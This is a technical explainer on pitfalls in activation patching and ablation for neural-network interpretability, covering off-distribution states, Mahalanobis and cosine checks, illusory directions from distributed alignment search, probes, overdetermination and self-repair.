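Other weighted averages of A1 and A2 score higher. With weight w on A1 and 1 − w on A2, the score is 0.5w − 0.25 when w is above 0.5 and 0.5 − w when it is below. The score is therefore positive everywhere on the line except at the midpoint, though it is small nearby. Mean ablation with the class-A average would put the network at that midpoint, the only state on the line that it does not classify as A.

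Something similar can happen in trained networks. The slides *CD3 Hack Friday 05 15 26* (2026) describe work by Wurgaft and colleagues in which moving activations along a straight line made the output jump between non-adjacent values of a concept. The natural states lie on a curved surface, and the line passed through its interior. A state can therefore be inside the convex hull of the natural states without being natural itself.

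### Large departures that change nothing

In the same network, a state can be moved very far from the natural ones without changing the output. Adding (2, 0, 5, −3) to the inputs changes none of the three units. In u₁, for example, the change in x₁ adds 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and the change in x₄ subtracts 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Applied to A1, this gives (3, 0, 6, −3), which is about 6.2 from the nearest natural state. Patched B1 is only 0.87 from the nearest natural state, but it activates the hidden pathway.

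A layer's null space is the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. A departure from the usual distribution within this space doesn't undermine claims about the layer's output, but it can undermine some claims about what happens inside the layer. In the example, measuring only how much x₁ contributes to u₁ would give an unusual answer.

An off-distribution state can also be harmless because it does not cross a decision boundary. Suppose later layers use only the sign of variable A, and A is normally large and positive whenever variable B is large. Patching a small positive value into A when B is large creates a combination that no input produces, but the output stays the same because A is still positive.

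Sometimes later layers do not read an activation. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) note that the last 18 of the 42 layers in Gemma-4-E4B-it reuse attention information from earlier layers, so no later computation reads the residual stream from layer 23 onward, except at the final token position. Overwriting the unread activations with any values would have no effect, so the null result would not show what information they contain.

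Grant and colleagues also propose a procedure for testing whether a departure is harmless:

1. Find the natural states of the intended class that are nearest to the altered state.
2. Fit a flat surface to them, using the directions in which they vary most.
3. Project the altered state onto that surface, and call the difference v.
4. Add v to many natural states. If no output changes by more than a chosen tolerance, classify the departure as harmless.

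For patched B1, v is (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Adding it to A1 raises the score from 0.25 to 0.5, and adding it to A2 raises the score from 0.5 to 1, so the procedure correctly gives a warning. But adding v to either B state changes nothing, so a researcher who tested only class B, where the patched states came from, would wrongly conclude that the departure was harmless. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is approximate and may miss changes that depend on context.

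### A change that stays dormant

To show how a patch can have a delayed effect, Grant and colleagues add a context value c and a third class, C, to the network. A final layer computes one score for each class, and the highest score wins:

A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + c − 1

If A and B tie for the highest score, the network outputs A. For patched B1, u₃ is 0.5 and the other units are 0, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. When c is 0, the network outputs A, and the patch appears to work as intended. Once c passes 0.75, the network outputs C.

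In natural states u₃ is 0, so C scores c − 1. For A1 and both B states, the highest competing score is 0.25, so c must exceed 1.25 for the network to output C. For A2, c must exceed 1.5. If c is 1, the patched state gives C but none of the natural states does. Grant and colleagues say that natural states would not give C when c is below 1, but the exact calculation shows that only the patched state gives C over a wider range of c, from 0.75 to 1.25.

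They call this a dormant behavioral change. Ruling out such changes completely would require testing every context, which is not feasible. They recommend reporting any departure outside the null space and repeating the intervention in different contexts. In this example, checking which units are active would reveal the problem even when c is 0, because u₃ is already active. Many language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their units are rarely exactly 0, and the check needs a threshold for counting a unit as active.

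### Mahalanobis distance and the cut-off of 2

A common way to measure how unusual an activation is uses the Mahalanobis distance. It compares an activation a with the natural average μ, taking into account how natural activations vary:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. *Why Training-Free Token Reduction Collapses* (2026) explains that when correlations are small, D is approximately the length of a vector of z-scores, which give each coordinate's distance from its average in standard deviations.

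A distance measure must include correlations to detect unusual combinations of values. Suppose two neurons each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.99. In the states (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), each neuron is 1.5 standard deviations from its average. Ignoring the correlation gives a distance of 2.1 for both states. The full formula gives 1.5 for (1.5, 1.5) but 21 for (1.5, −1.5), because the two neurons almost always have similar values.

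The size of D also depends on the number of dimensions. Each squared z-score averages 1 over the natural states, so D² averages d when there are d dimensions, and a typical D is therefore close to √d. A cut-off of 2 makes sense for a single number, because 95% of normally distributed values are within two standard deviations of the average. In more dimensions, it soon rejects most natural states:

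| Dimensions | Normally distributed natural states with D of at most 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 4,096 | Practically none |

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) introduces a software library for studying reward models, which score language models' answers during training. The library computes a Mahalanobis distance, D, for each patched component and warns if it exceeds 2. The two models tested have activations with d = 4,096 coordinates, so a typical natural state has a D of about √d, or 64. The paper's formula does not divide by √d. If the code follows the formula, the check will flag nearly every natural state. If the code does divide by √d, natural states will score about 1, and a cut-off of 2 will miss all but very large departures.

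Users can run the check on ordinary activations that they did not use to fit μ and Σ, then set the cut-off at a high percentile of the resulting distances, such as the 95th. This cut-off does not assume that activations follow a normal distribution, which they may not.

Using new activations matters because Σ is hard to estimate. A sample of 1,000 activations can vary in at most 999 directions, so at least 3,097 of the 4,096 directions have no measured variation and the estimated Σ has no inverse. Researchers usually fix this by adding a small number to each variance. *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) describes a detector for unusual images that adds 0.01. Moving an activation by one unit in a direction without measured variation then gives a distance of 10. Adding 0.0001 would give a distance of 100, so the choice of number can determine whether a state looks unusual.

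The distance D can also miss unnatural averages. When the replacement value is the mean μ, D is 0 by definition, even if no input produces that value. Natural states in 4,096 dimensions have distances near 64, so a D of 0 is very unusual, but a test that flags only large distances will accept it. Some methods compare an activation with the average for its class, and *MahaVar* (2026) describes a version that also uses the distance from the data as a whole. However, a class average can itself be unnatural, as the midpoint of A1 and A2 shows. The distance to the nearest recorded natural state is more useful here because it isn't measured from an average.

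Nadaf's library labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if it changes the difference between the model's scores for two answers by at least 10%, and "harmless" otherwise. But a large effect may mean only that the component is important, which is what patching is meant to find out. If the distance check flags every patch, "pernicious" means only that the effect was at least 10%. A small effect doesn't prove that a patch is harmless, because the change may be dormant. Nadaf presents the classification as a plausible interpretation and the check as a partial mitigation.

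*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out that distances of this kind measure how natural an activation is only at the place where the researcher changed it. Later activations may be more or less natural. Patched B2 has unnatural inputs but natural hidden values, while resampling can insert a natural value that later components combine with conflicting ones. A researcher should therefore also compare the activations in later layers with natural ones.

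### When a cosine of 0.99 is too low

Another common check compares the direction and length of an activation before and after the intervention. The cosine between the two activations is 1 when they point in the same direction, and the ratio of their norms is 1 when they have the same length. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used both measures in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, a study of how models arrive at statements such as "Almost certain". In Gemma 3 27B, they found a signal of confidence at the line break after the model's answer.

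One of their experiments steered the model by adding a vector that separates high-confidence from low-confidence trials. Strengths of 2 and 5 meant adding a vector 6% or 15% as long as the activation. To establish a natural range, they compared activations from 3,000 ordinary trials with one another. All the altered activations had cosines above 0.99 with the originals, and norm ratios between 0.91 and 1.10. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that both measures were well within the natural range, but their own figures contradict this for steering at strength 5:

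| Token position | Strength | Cosine with original | Natural range, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line break after the answer | 2 | 0.999 | 0.998 to 1.000 |
| Line break after the answer | 5 | 0.992 to 0.994 | 0.998 to 1.000 |
| Next token | 2 | 0.998 to 0.999 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| Next token | 5 | 0.993 to 0.995 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

A cosine of 0.992 is an angle of about 7.3 degrees, and 0.998 is about 3.6 degrees, so the stronger steering turned the activation about twice as far as the limit of the natural range. The main finding does not depend on this strength, since steering also had an effect at strengths 1 and 2.

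Cosine similarity can stay close to 1 after a large change if the activations share a large constant part. Suppose the natural activations are (100, 2) and (100, −2), so only the second number carries information. Changing it from 2 to 10, five times its natural size, still leaves a cosine of 0.997 with the original. Subtracting the average activation, (100, 0), gives (0, 2) and (0, 10), and comparing their lengths reveals the change, although their cosine is 1.

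Mean ablation also passed the check, with a cosine of 0.999 and a norm ratio of 0.995. But Kumaran and colleagues say that averaging high-confidence and low-confidence activations does not represent medium confidence, just as averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not give "mediocre". More generally, an altered activation can be as close to the original as other natural activations are, but differ from it in a direction in which natural activations never vary.

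### Control perturbations

Controls test whether the network would respond in the same way to any disturbance. You et al. used two controls in a study of when language models ask an expert for help. The models could answer a question themselves or pay points for the expert's answer. To see how the price affected this choice, the researchers copied residual-stream activations between prompts that stated different prices.

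The first control replaced an activation with itself. This should change nothing, so it can expose errors in the code. But it leaves the network in a natural state, so it cannot show whether the real patch causes problems by putting the network in an unnatural one.

The second control was a random perturbation of equal size, whose effect they subtracted from that of the patch:

(patched − unmodified) − (random − unmodified)

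They averaged this over questions and patched in both directions. In 18 of 36 comparisons, both patches significantly shifted the models' preference for asking in the predicted direction.

Comparing the patch with a random perturbation of the same size can rule out that any change that large would have had the same effect, but not that the patch activated a hidden pathway, which may respond only to a specific direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so it is unlikely to activate such a pathway. It also moves the activation mostly in directions in which natural states hardly vary, so it can be less natural than the patch and still have less effect.

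Kumaran and colleagues disrupted a model's access to the answer, then restored the original activation at either the line break or the next token. Restoring it at the line break recovered 24.3% of the model's confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none, even though the disruption had changed both activations by about the same amount. They say this rules out generic effects of being off distribution. It is good evidence against general disruption, but later layers may use the two positions differently, so a hidden pathway could respond to only one of them.

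Their swap experiment has a better control. They copied the activation at the line break from a donor trial into a recipient trial, where the donor had either the same level of confidence as the recipient or the opposite level. Both kinds of swap insert a natural activation that belongs to a different question. They used the same recipients for both and matched the donors for length. Opposite-level swaps moved the stated confidence toward the donor's, beyond any change that same-level swaps caused.

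Mixing activations from different questions therefore cannot fully explain the difference between the two kinds of swap. But putting a high-confidence activation into a low-confidence trial also creates a mismatch in confidence, which same-level swaps do not. A researcher could test whether this mismatch activates a hidden pathway by comparing later-layer activations after the swap with those from ordinary high-confidence trials.

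## Check directions that were found by optimization

A researcher who patches a whole attention head chooses it before seeing any result. But the information of interest is often spread across many neurons that also carry other information, so researchers use an algorithm to search for a direction, or a subspace of several directions, whose replacement changes the output as desired. The search selects among a vast number of candidates by their effect on the output, so it can find one that changes the output through a pathway the network does not normally use.

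### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced such a method, distributed alignment search. They illustrate the need for it with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both its inputs are 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where a positive output means "true"

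On the input (0, 1), the output is −1.2, or "false". If the network represents the two inputs separately, copying the first input's value from a run on (1, 1) should change the answer to "true". Copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false". But h₁ and h₂ are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, copy the first coordinate and rotate again, the output is 0.08, or "true", so the network does represent the inputs separately, though not in separate neurons.

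In a large network nobody knows the right rotation, so the method learns it:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as "the first two objects are equal".
2. For pairs of inputs, a base and a source, the researcher computes what the algorithm would output on the base input if the variable had its value from the source.
3. The network processes both inputs. A rotation converts the activations to new coordinates, a few coordinates of the base take the source's values, and the reverse rotation restores the original format before the run continues.
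4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network, to bring the output closer to the algorithm's.

For a single direction v of length 1, step 3 changes the base activation to

a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base) v

The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. In one test, a network saw two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the objects were equal in both pairs or in neither. Distributed alignment search matched the network to an algorithm that first computes whether each pair is equal, and the accuracy was 100%. No alignment with whole neurons exceeded 73%.

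Step 4 uses only the output, so it does not favor directions that the network relies on. Geiger and colleagues also searched untrained networks with random weights. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. They conclude that the method cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure. But the rise means that a large enough layer contains usable directions that did not come from training.

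### A direction made of two unrelated parts

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a direction can steer the output without carrying the information in normal operation. Patching a direction has an effect only if the activation along it differs between the two inputs and later layers respond to that difference. One direction can meet both conditions by combining a disconnected part, which varies with the input but doesn't affect later layers, with a dormant part, which would affect the output if it changed but hardly varies on natural inputs.

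Their example is a network with one input x, three hidden neurons and one output:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The input reaches the output through h₃. Neuron h₁ is disconnected from the output, and h₂ is dormant. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) differ by (4, 0, 4). The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference along this direction is 4/√2, so patching it adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation.

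| Replaced part | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching the halfway direction has the same effect on the output as patching h₃, although neither h₁ nor h₂ normally contributes to the output. The patch uses a difference in h₁ to change h₂, which is 0 on every input without the patch. The change in h₂ then affects the output through a connection that is normally inactive.

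In the last row, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 gives (3, −2, 1) and an output of −3, a change of −4 where the first direction gave +4. On natural inputs the two directions always change together, so their effects cancel. We can therefore describe h₁ and h₂ as carrying either two opposite signals or no signal.

### The order of two names in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The model's answer depends partly on a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this signal, and the name mover heads in later layers read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

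Distributed alignment search nevertheless found an effective direction among that MLP's 3,072 neurons. The researchers patched between sentences that differ only in whether they begin "Then, Mary and John" or "Then, John and Mary". A successful patch makes the model prefer the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The researchers measured the percentage by which the logit difference fell, so 0% means no change and more than 100% means the model on average preferred the wrong name.

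The MLP's output matrix converts 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on anything later. The researchers could therefore split the direction into an unread part, which lies in this null space, and a read part. For comparison, they repeated the search in the residual stream after layer 8, where "read" means read by the three name movers.

| Replaced part | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
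|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, read part of the direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, unread part of the direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, read part of the direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, unread part of the direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

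Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, but replacing one direction within that activation removed almost half of the preference. These results come from names, objects and a sentence template that the search had not used, so the direction's effect was not specific to the training sentences.

The table contains two of their tests for the illusion. The first removes the unread part, which should make no difference if the direction is faithful. In the MLP this cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, but in the residual stream it changed little. The second test replaces the whole layer. They added three more:

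- They compared how far apart the two word orders lie along each part of the direction. The unread part separated them much more clearly than the read part did, as expected of a disconnected and a dormant part.
- They measured the MLP's contribution along the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention. It barely depended on word order before the patch. Afterwards it depended on it strongly, and in the opposite sense.
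- They repeated the search with random weights in place of the MLP's own, adding the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The new direction had an even larger effect.

The last result suggests that the direction reflects the MLP's position in the network more than anything the MLP learned. Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in any MLP between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it, because the MLP's neurons vary with the signal and its output matrix can write in almost any direction. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, through which all the information at a position must pass.

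They also offer an explanation for why Meng and colleagues' method of editing facts, which changes the weights of one MLP layer, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, and its effect almost disappears without the unread part of that direction. A successful edit therefore does not show where the model stores the fact.

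### The reply from the method's developers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks represent information, and that a good method should discover them.

They first argue that the test of removing the unread part would reject even h₃, which obviously carries the signal. The output reads the hidden values with weights (0, 2, 1), so the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an unread part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a read part (0, 0.4, 0.2). In their calculation, patching with the read part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

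The read part calculated this way has length 0.45, but patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling it gives (0, 0.89, 0.45), and patching along that vector gives exactly 5. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the discrepancy larger. So h₃ passes the test, but so does the illusory direction, because the network has only one output and every direction therefore has the same read part after rescaling. The example cannot show whether the test works in an MLP layer with 768 outputs.

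Their broader point does not depend on this calculation. The directions in which a layer's activations naturally vary need not be perpendicular to the directions that the next layer ignores. A faithful direction can therefore include a part that the next layer ignores, so finding such a part is not enough to dismiss the direction. They add that interchange interventions stay within the natural variation "by construction". That is true when a researcher replaces a whole layer, but not when the researcher patches a single direction, as the state (3, 2, 1) shows.

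Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. The logit difference can fall by a large fraction when the probabilities barely change. For example, it halves if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. In GPT-2 small, however, the average difference was about 3.3, which makes the right name about 27 times as likely as the wrong one. Removing 46.7% of that difference would leave the right name about 6 times as likely. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components normally share this signal, so one component that shifts half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

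Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to return the source's answer and would probably not work for other facts. The conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), adds Geiger as an author. It attributes the illusion to "naïve approaches" and reports that it seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

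Both sides accept that h₁ and h₂ can be described in two ways. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. Makelov and colleagues show that after a rotation of the hidden layer, the illusory direction takes the role h₃ had before. But they argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, and that exact cancellation in every MLP along the path would be surprising.

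To explain how the model normally works, the whole-layer result matters more than how we describe the layer's contents. Even if the layer contains two signals that cancel, their sum does not help the model choose the right name. The learned direction shows what intervening in that layer can make the network do, but not why GPT-2 normally answers "Mary".

### When a part has more effect than the whole

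Patching a learned direction often scores higher than patching the whole activation that contains it. On the CausalGym benchmark, distributed alignment search, which learns such directions, typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask whether the excess comes from the network or from the training objective. They compare against whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at the same place and involves no learning.

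Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. If the later layers are approximately linear over the change, then:

- patching the whole state changes the output by w·Δ
- patching along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ)
- the effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w·Δ
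- the largest effect of any one direction is (w·Δ + |w||Δ|)/2

Patching part of the state therefore has more effect than patching all of it exactly when patching the rest would move the output back. In the three-neuron network, w is (0, 2, 1) and Δ is (4, 0, 4), so patching the whole state adds 4. Patching along the best single direction adds 8.3, which takes the output to 9.3, although the source input gives only 5. If w and Δ are perpendicular, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along some direction still does. This is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

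Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer and so favors such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last layer's output at the final position, where whole-state patching has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Directions trained with cross-entropy had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When the objective instead penalized any difference from the effect of changing the input, the median difference was 3%.

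By this standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful is inflated, since patching it lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while patching the whole state lowered it by 123.6%. An inflated direction can still be useful, but its extra effect is not evidence of a cleaner representation. Correcting the size of the effect does not guarantee the right mechanism either. In the three-neuron network, h₃ and the illusory direction both add exactly 4, so an objective aimed at 4 cannot distinguish them.

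In six smaller models, patching cross-entropy directions had significantly more effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one example, a model judged a movie review. Patching the verb's whole state in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of changing the review, while patching only the learned direction produced 86%. Much of the excess arose because the patch increased the final word's attention to the verb. Holding all later attention weights at their original values removed 58% of the summed excess across all places, but kept 90% of the summed effect of whole-state patching.

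At 4,300 places, patching the learned direction had an effect although patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input. A critic could again say that two real signals cancel there, but Tanyel and Ayvaz answer that the rest of the network receives only their sum. Whole-state patching, their reference, is also limited because replacing the state at one position mixes two runs. In one model, whole-state patching at two words had about 120% of the effect of changing the whole input.

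### Small edits can open hidden pathways

None of these patches has to be large. Tanyel and Ayvaz's proof uses the fact that patching a direction or subspace always puts the activation on a sphere whose diameter runs from the base activation to the source activation, so the patched activation is never further from either of them than they are from each other. Such a patch will pass a check that compares the size of the edit with ordinary differences between inputs.

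The distance to the nearest natural state can be just as uninformative. In the three-neuron network, natural states have the form (t, 0, t). The illusory patch produces (3, 2, 1), which is 2.4 from the nearest natural state, while the patch to h₃ produces (1, 0, 5), which is 2.8 away. The misleading patch is therefore closer to a natural state than the faithful one. The h₃ patch creates a mismatch with h₁, which is harmless because no later computation uses h₁. The illusory patch changes h₂ by only 2, but h₂ has the largest weight in the output.

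In a layer with thousands of neurons, a shift along one dormant direction adds even less to the total distance, so the researcher also has to check how later components respond, as in Grant and colleagues' four-input network.

### Probes whose directions do nothing

Researchers also find directions with linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. Probes are trained without interventions, so activations along a probe's direction can vary with the quantity without affecting the output, which is the opposite of distributed alignment search's weakness.

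Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why this happens with ordinary least squares regression. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each one is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, so its weight is 0.5. Another hardly varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Its weight is 10, so it dominates the probe. Ridge regression uses a positive λ to prevent this. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights become about 0.50 and 0.10.

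They tested both kinds of probe in Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts about people born in the 20th century. They copied the activation along each direction from one person's prompt to another's and measured how far the model's predicted decade of birth was from the first person's.

| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the intervention | Angle to the distributed alignment search direction |
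|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The ordinary probe predicted the birth year most accurately, but intervening on its direction was no better than doing nothing. Testing the probe on new examples revealed a problem in Llama, where its error rose sharply. In a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task, however, the ordinary probe was still more accurate on new examples than the ridge probe, and intervening on its direction still had no effect.

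The ridge probe and distributed alignment search fit different things, so their agreement is useful evidence. It is not fully independent, since Emneby and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best intervention result. Copying values from a real source, which they say limits the risk of unnatural states, does not rule out an illusory patch. The illusory patch in the three-neuron network also copies a real source's value, and its direction is only 45 degrees from h₁, from which a probe can read x perfectly. Whole-state patching at the same place would be a better safeguard.

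### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, so it can find only information that the network encodes linearly. Some features seem to have a curved encoding, which is a reason to allow more flexible functions. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if these functions are unrestricted, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Two of these assumptions are, roughly, that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every output.

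Intuitively, an activation that identifies its input also determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. A flexible enough function can rearrange the activations so that chosen coordinates hold those values. It can also map each new combination of coordinate values to an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. The function then carries out the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

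Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. With flexible alignments, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect object task, which they cannot perform. Trained models needed simpler alignments than untrained ones, so an alignment's complexity gives some information, but the researchers know of no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. Restricting the search to linear alignments avoids the trivial result but requires an assumption about how networks encode information.

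High accuracy is therefore evidence of a learned mechanism only if it exceeds what the same search can achieve without one. A researcher can measure this baseline by running the search on a copy of the network with random weights, using the same kind of function and the same number of dimensions. If the untrained copy scores as well, the alignment is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

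## Interpret an ablation that changes nothing

A component may have contributed to the output even if ablating it leaves the output the same. Another component may have been sufficient to produce that output by itself, or later components may have made up for the loss. Patching a learned direction can lead to the opposite mistake, since it can change the output through a part of the network that normally contributes nothing.

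### Two causes that are each enough

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses overdetermination, in which an effect has several simultaneous causes, each sufficient alone. Suppose the components h1 and h2 both copy an input x that is 0 or 1. An OR network outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, and an AND network outputs 1 only if both are. On ordinary inputs, both networks output x.

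| Experiment | OR output | AND output |
|---|---|---|
| Run on x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run on x = 1, set h1 to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run on x = 1, set h1 and h2 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run on x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run on x = 0, set h1 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ablating h1 has no effect in the OR network, although the output depends on h1 and h2 together. By Halpern's definition of actual cause, the pair of values is the cause and neither value is a cause alone. In the AND network, activating h1 on x = 0 also has no effect, because h2 is still 0. Mueller therefore recommends both removing active components and activating inactive ones.

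Even partial redundancy can mislead researchers. Suppose either of two neurons alone raises a third from 0 to 0.9, and both together raise it to 1. When both are active, ablating one lowers the third by only 0.1, and a researcher who keeps only components with larger effects will discard both. Mueller warns that some kinds of information may be more redundant than others, so such omissions could bias the overall picture of how a model works. But he also says that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that components with the same effect usually add to one another, which makes each one detectable.

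Testing every combination would settle the matter, but it quickly becomes impractical. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

### When later components compensate

In self-repair, components downstream of an ablation compensate for the loss by changing their output. Mueller treats this as preemption, in which a backup takes effect only when the first cause is missing. He expects ordinary ablation to reveal the first cause but not the backup. But if the backup restores the output completely, ablating the first cause reveals neither.

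*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) describes two simple networks in which an ablation has no effect. In both, a component x copies the input u, and the output is y = x + f.

- Erasure: f = −x, so a second component cancels the first and y is always 0.
- Self-repair: f is 0 while x equals u, and f is u otherwise. Setting x to 0 leaves y equal to u.

The erasing component is active on every input. In the self-repair network, f is 0 in every natural state and only the ablation activates it, so it is a hidden pathway.

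McGrath and colleagues looked for both patterns in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and resample ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, with values from 15 other prompts. For the model's most likely next token, they compared two quantities:

- the direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the token's logit when everything else stays fixed
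- the total effect, which is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers recompute

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct effect and can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 increased the contribution of the attention in layer 20. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This compensation was most closely related to the direct effect at layer 23, where a straight-line fit between the two explained 92% of the variance.

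Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout trains models to compensate in this way. DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout, so its compensation must have another explanation. McGrath and colleagues find the effect puzzling, since it protects the model against an ablation that never occurs in use.

### Single heads and the effect of rescaling

In the main experiment of *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B individually on a million tokens from its training data. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

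Researchers found self-repair in many later layers across several model families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the ablated head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair comes from normalization, which divides the final vector by a factor S proportional to its length. Ablating a helpful head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds, the logit changes by

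(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 lost by removing the head.

For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, S/S′ was above 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Another head is in the model's last layer, where only normalization can respond to its ablation. Zero ablating this head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been raising that logit.

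Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, with each token's figure limited to between 0 and 100%. They treat the number as rough. They also describe it as about 30% of the repair, which is a different quantity. If all forms of repair together restored 60% of the direct effect, rescaling's 30% would be half of the repair.

Another part of the repair comes from neurons that oppose earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The logit falls by only 0.3, and the other 0.7 counts as repair. In Llama-7B, the single most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neuron responsible differed between prompts.

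### A normal function or a reaction to the ablation

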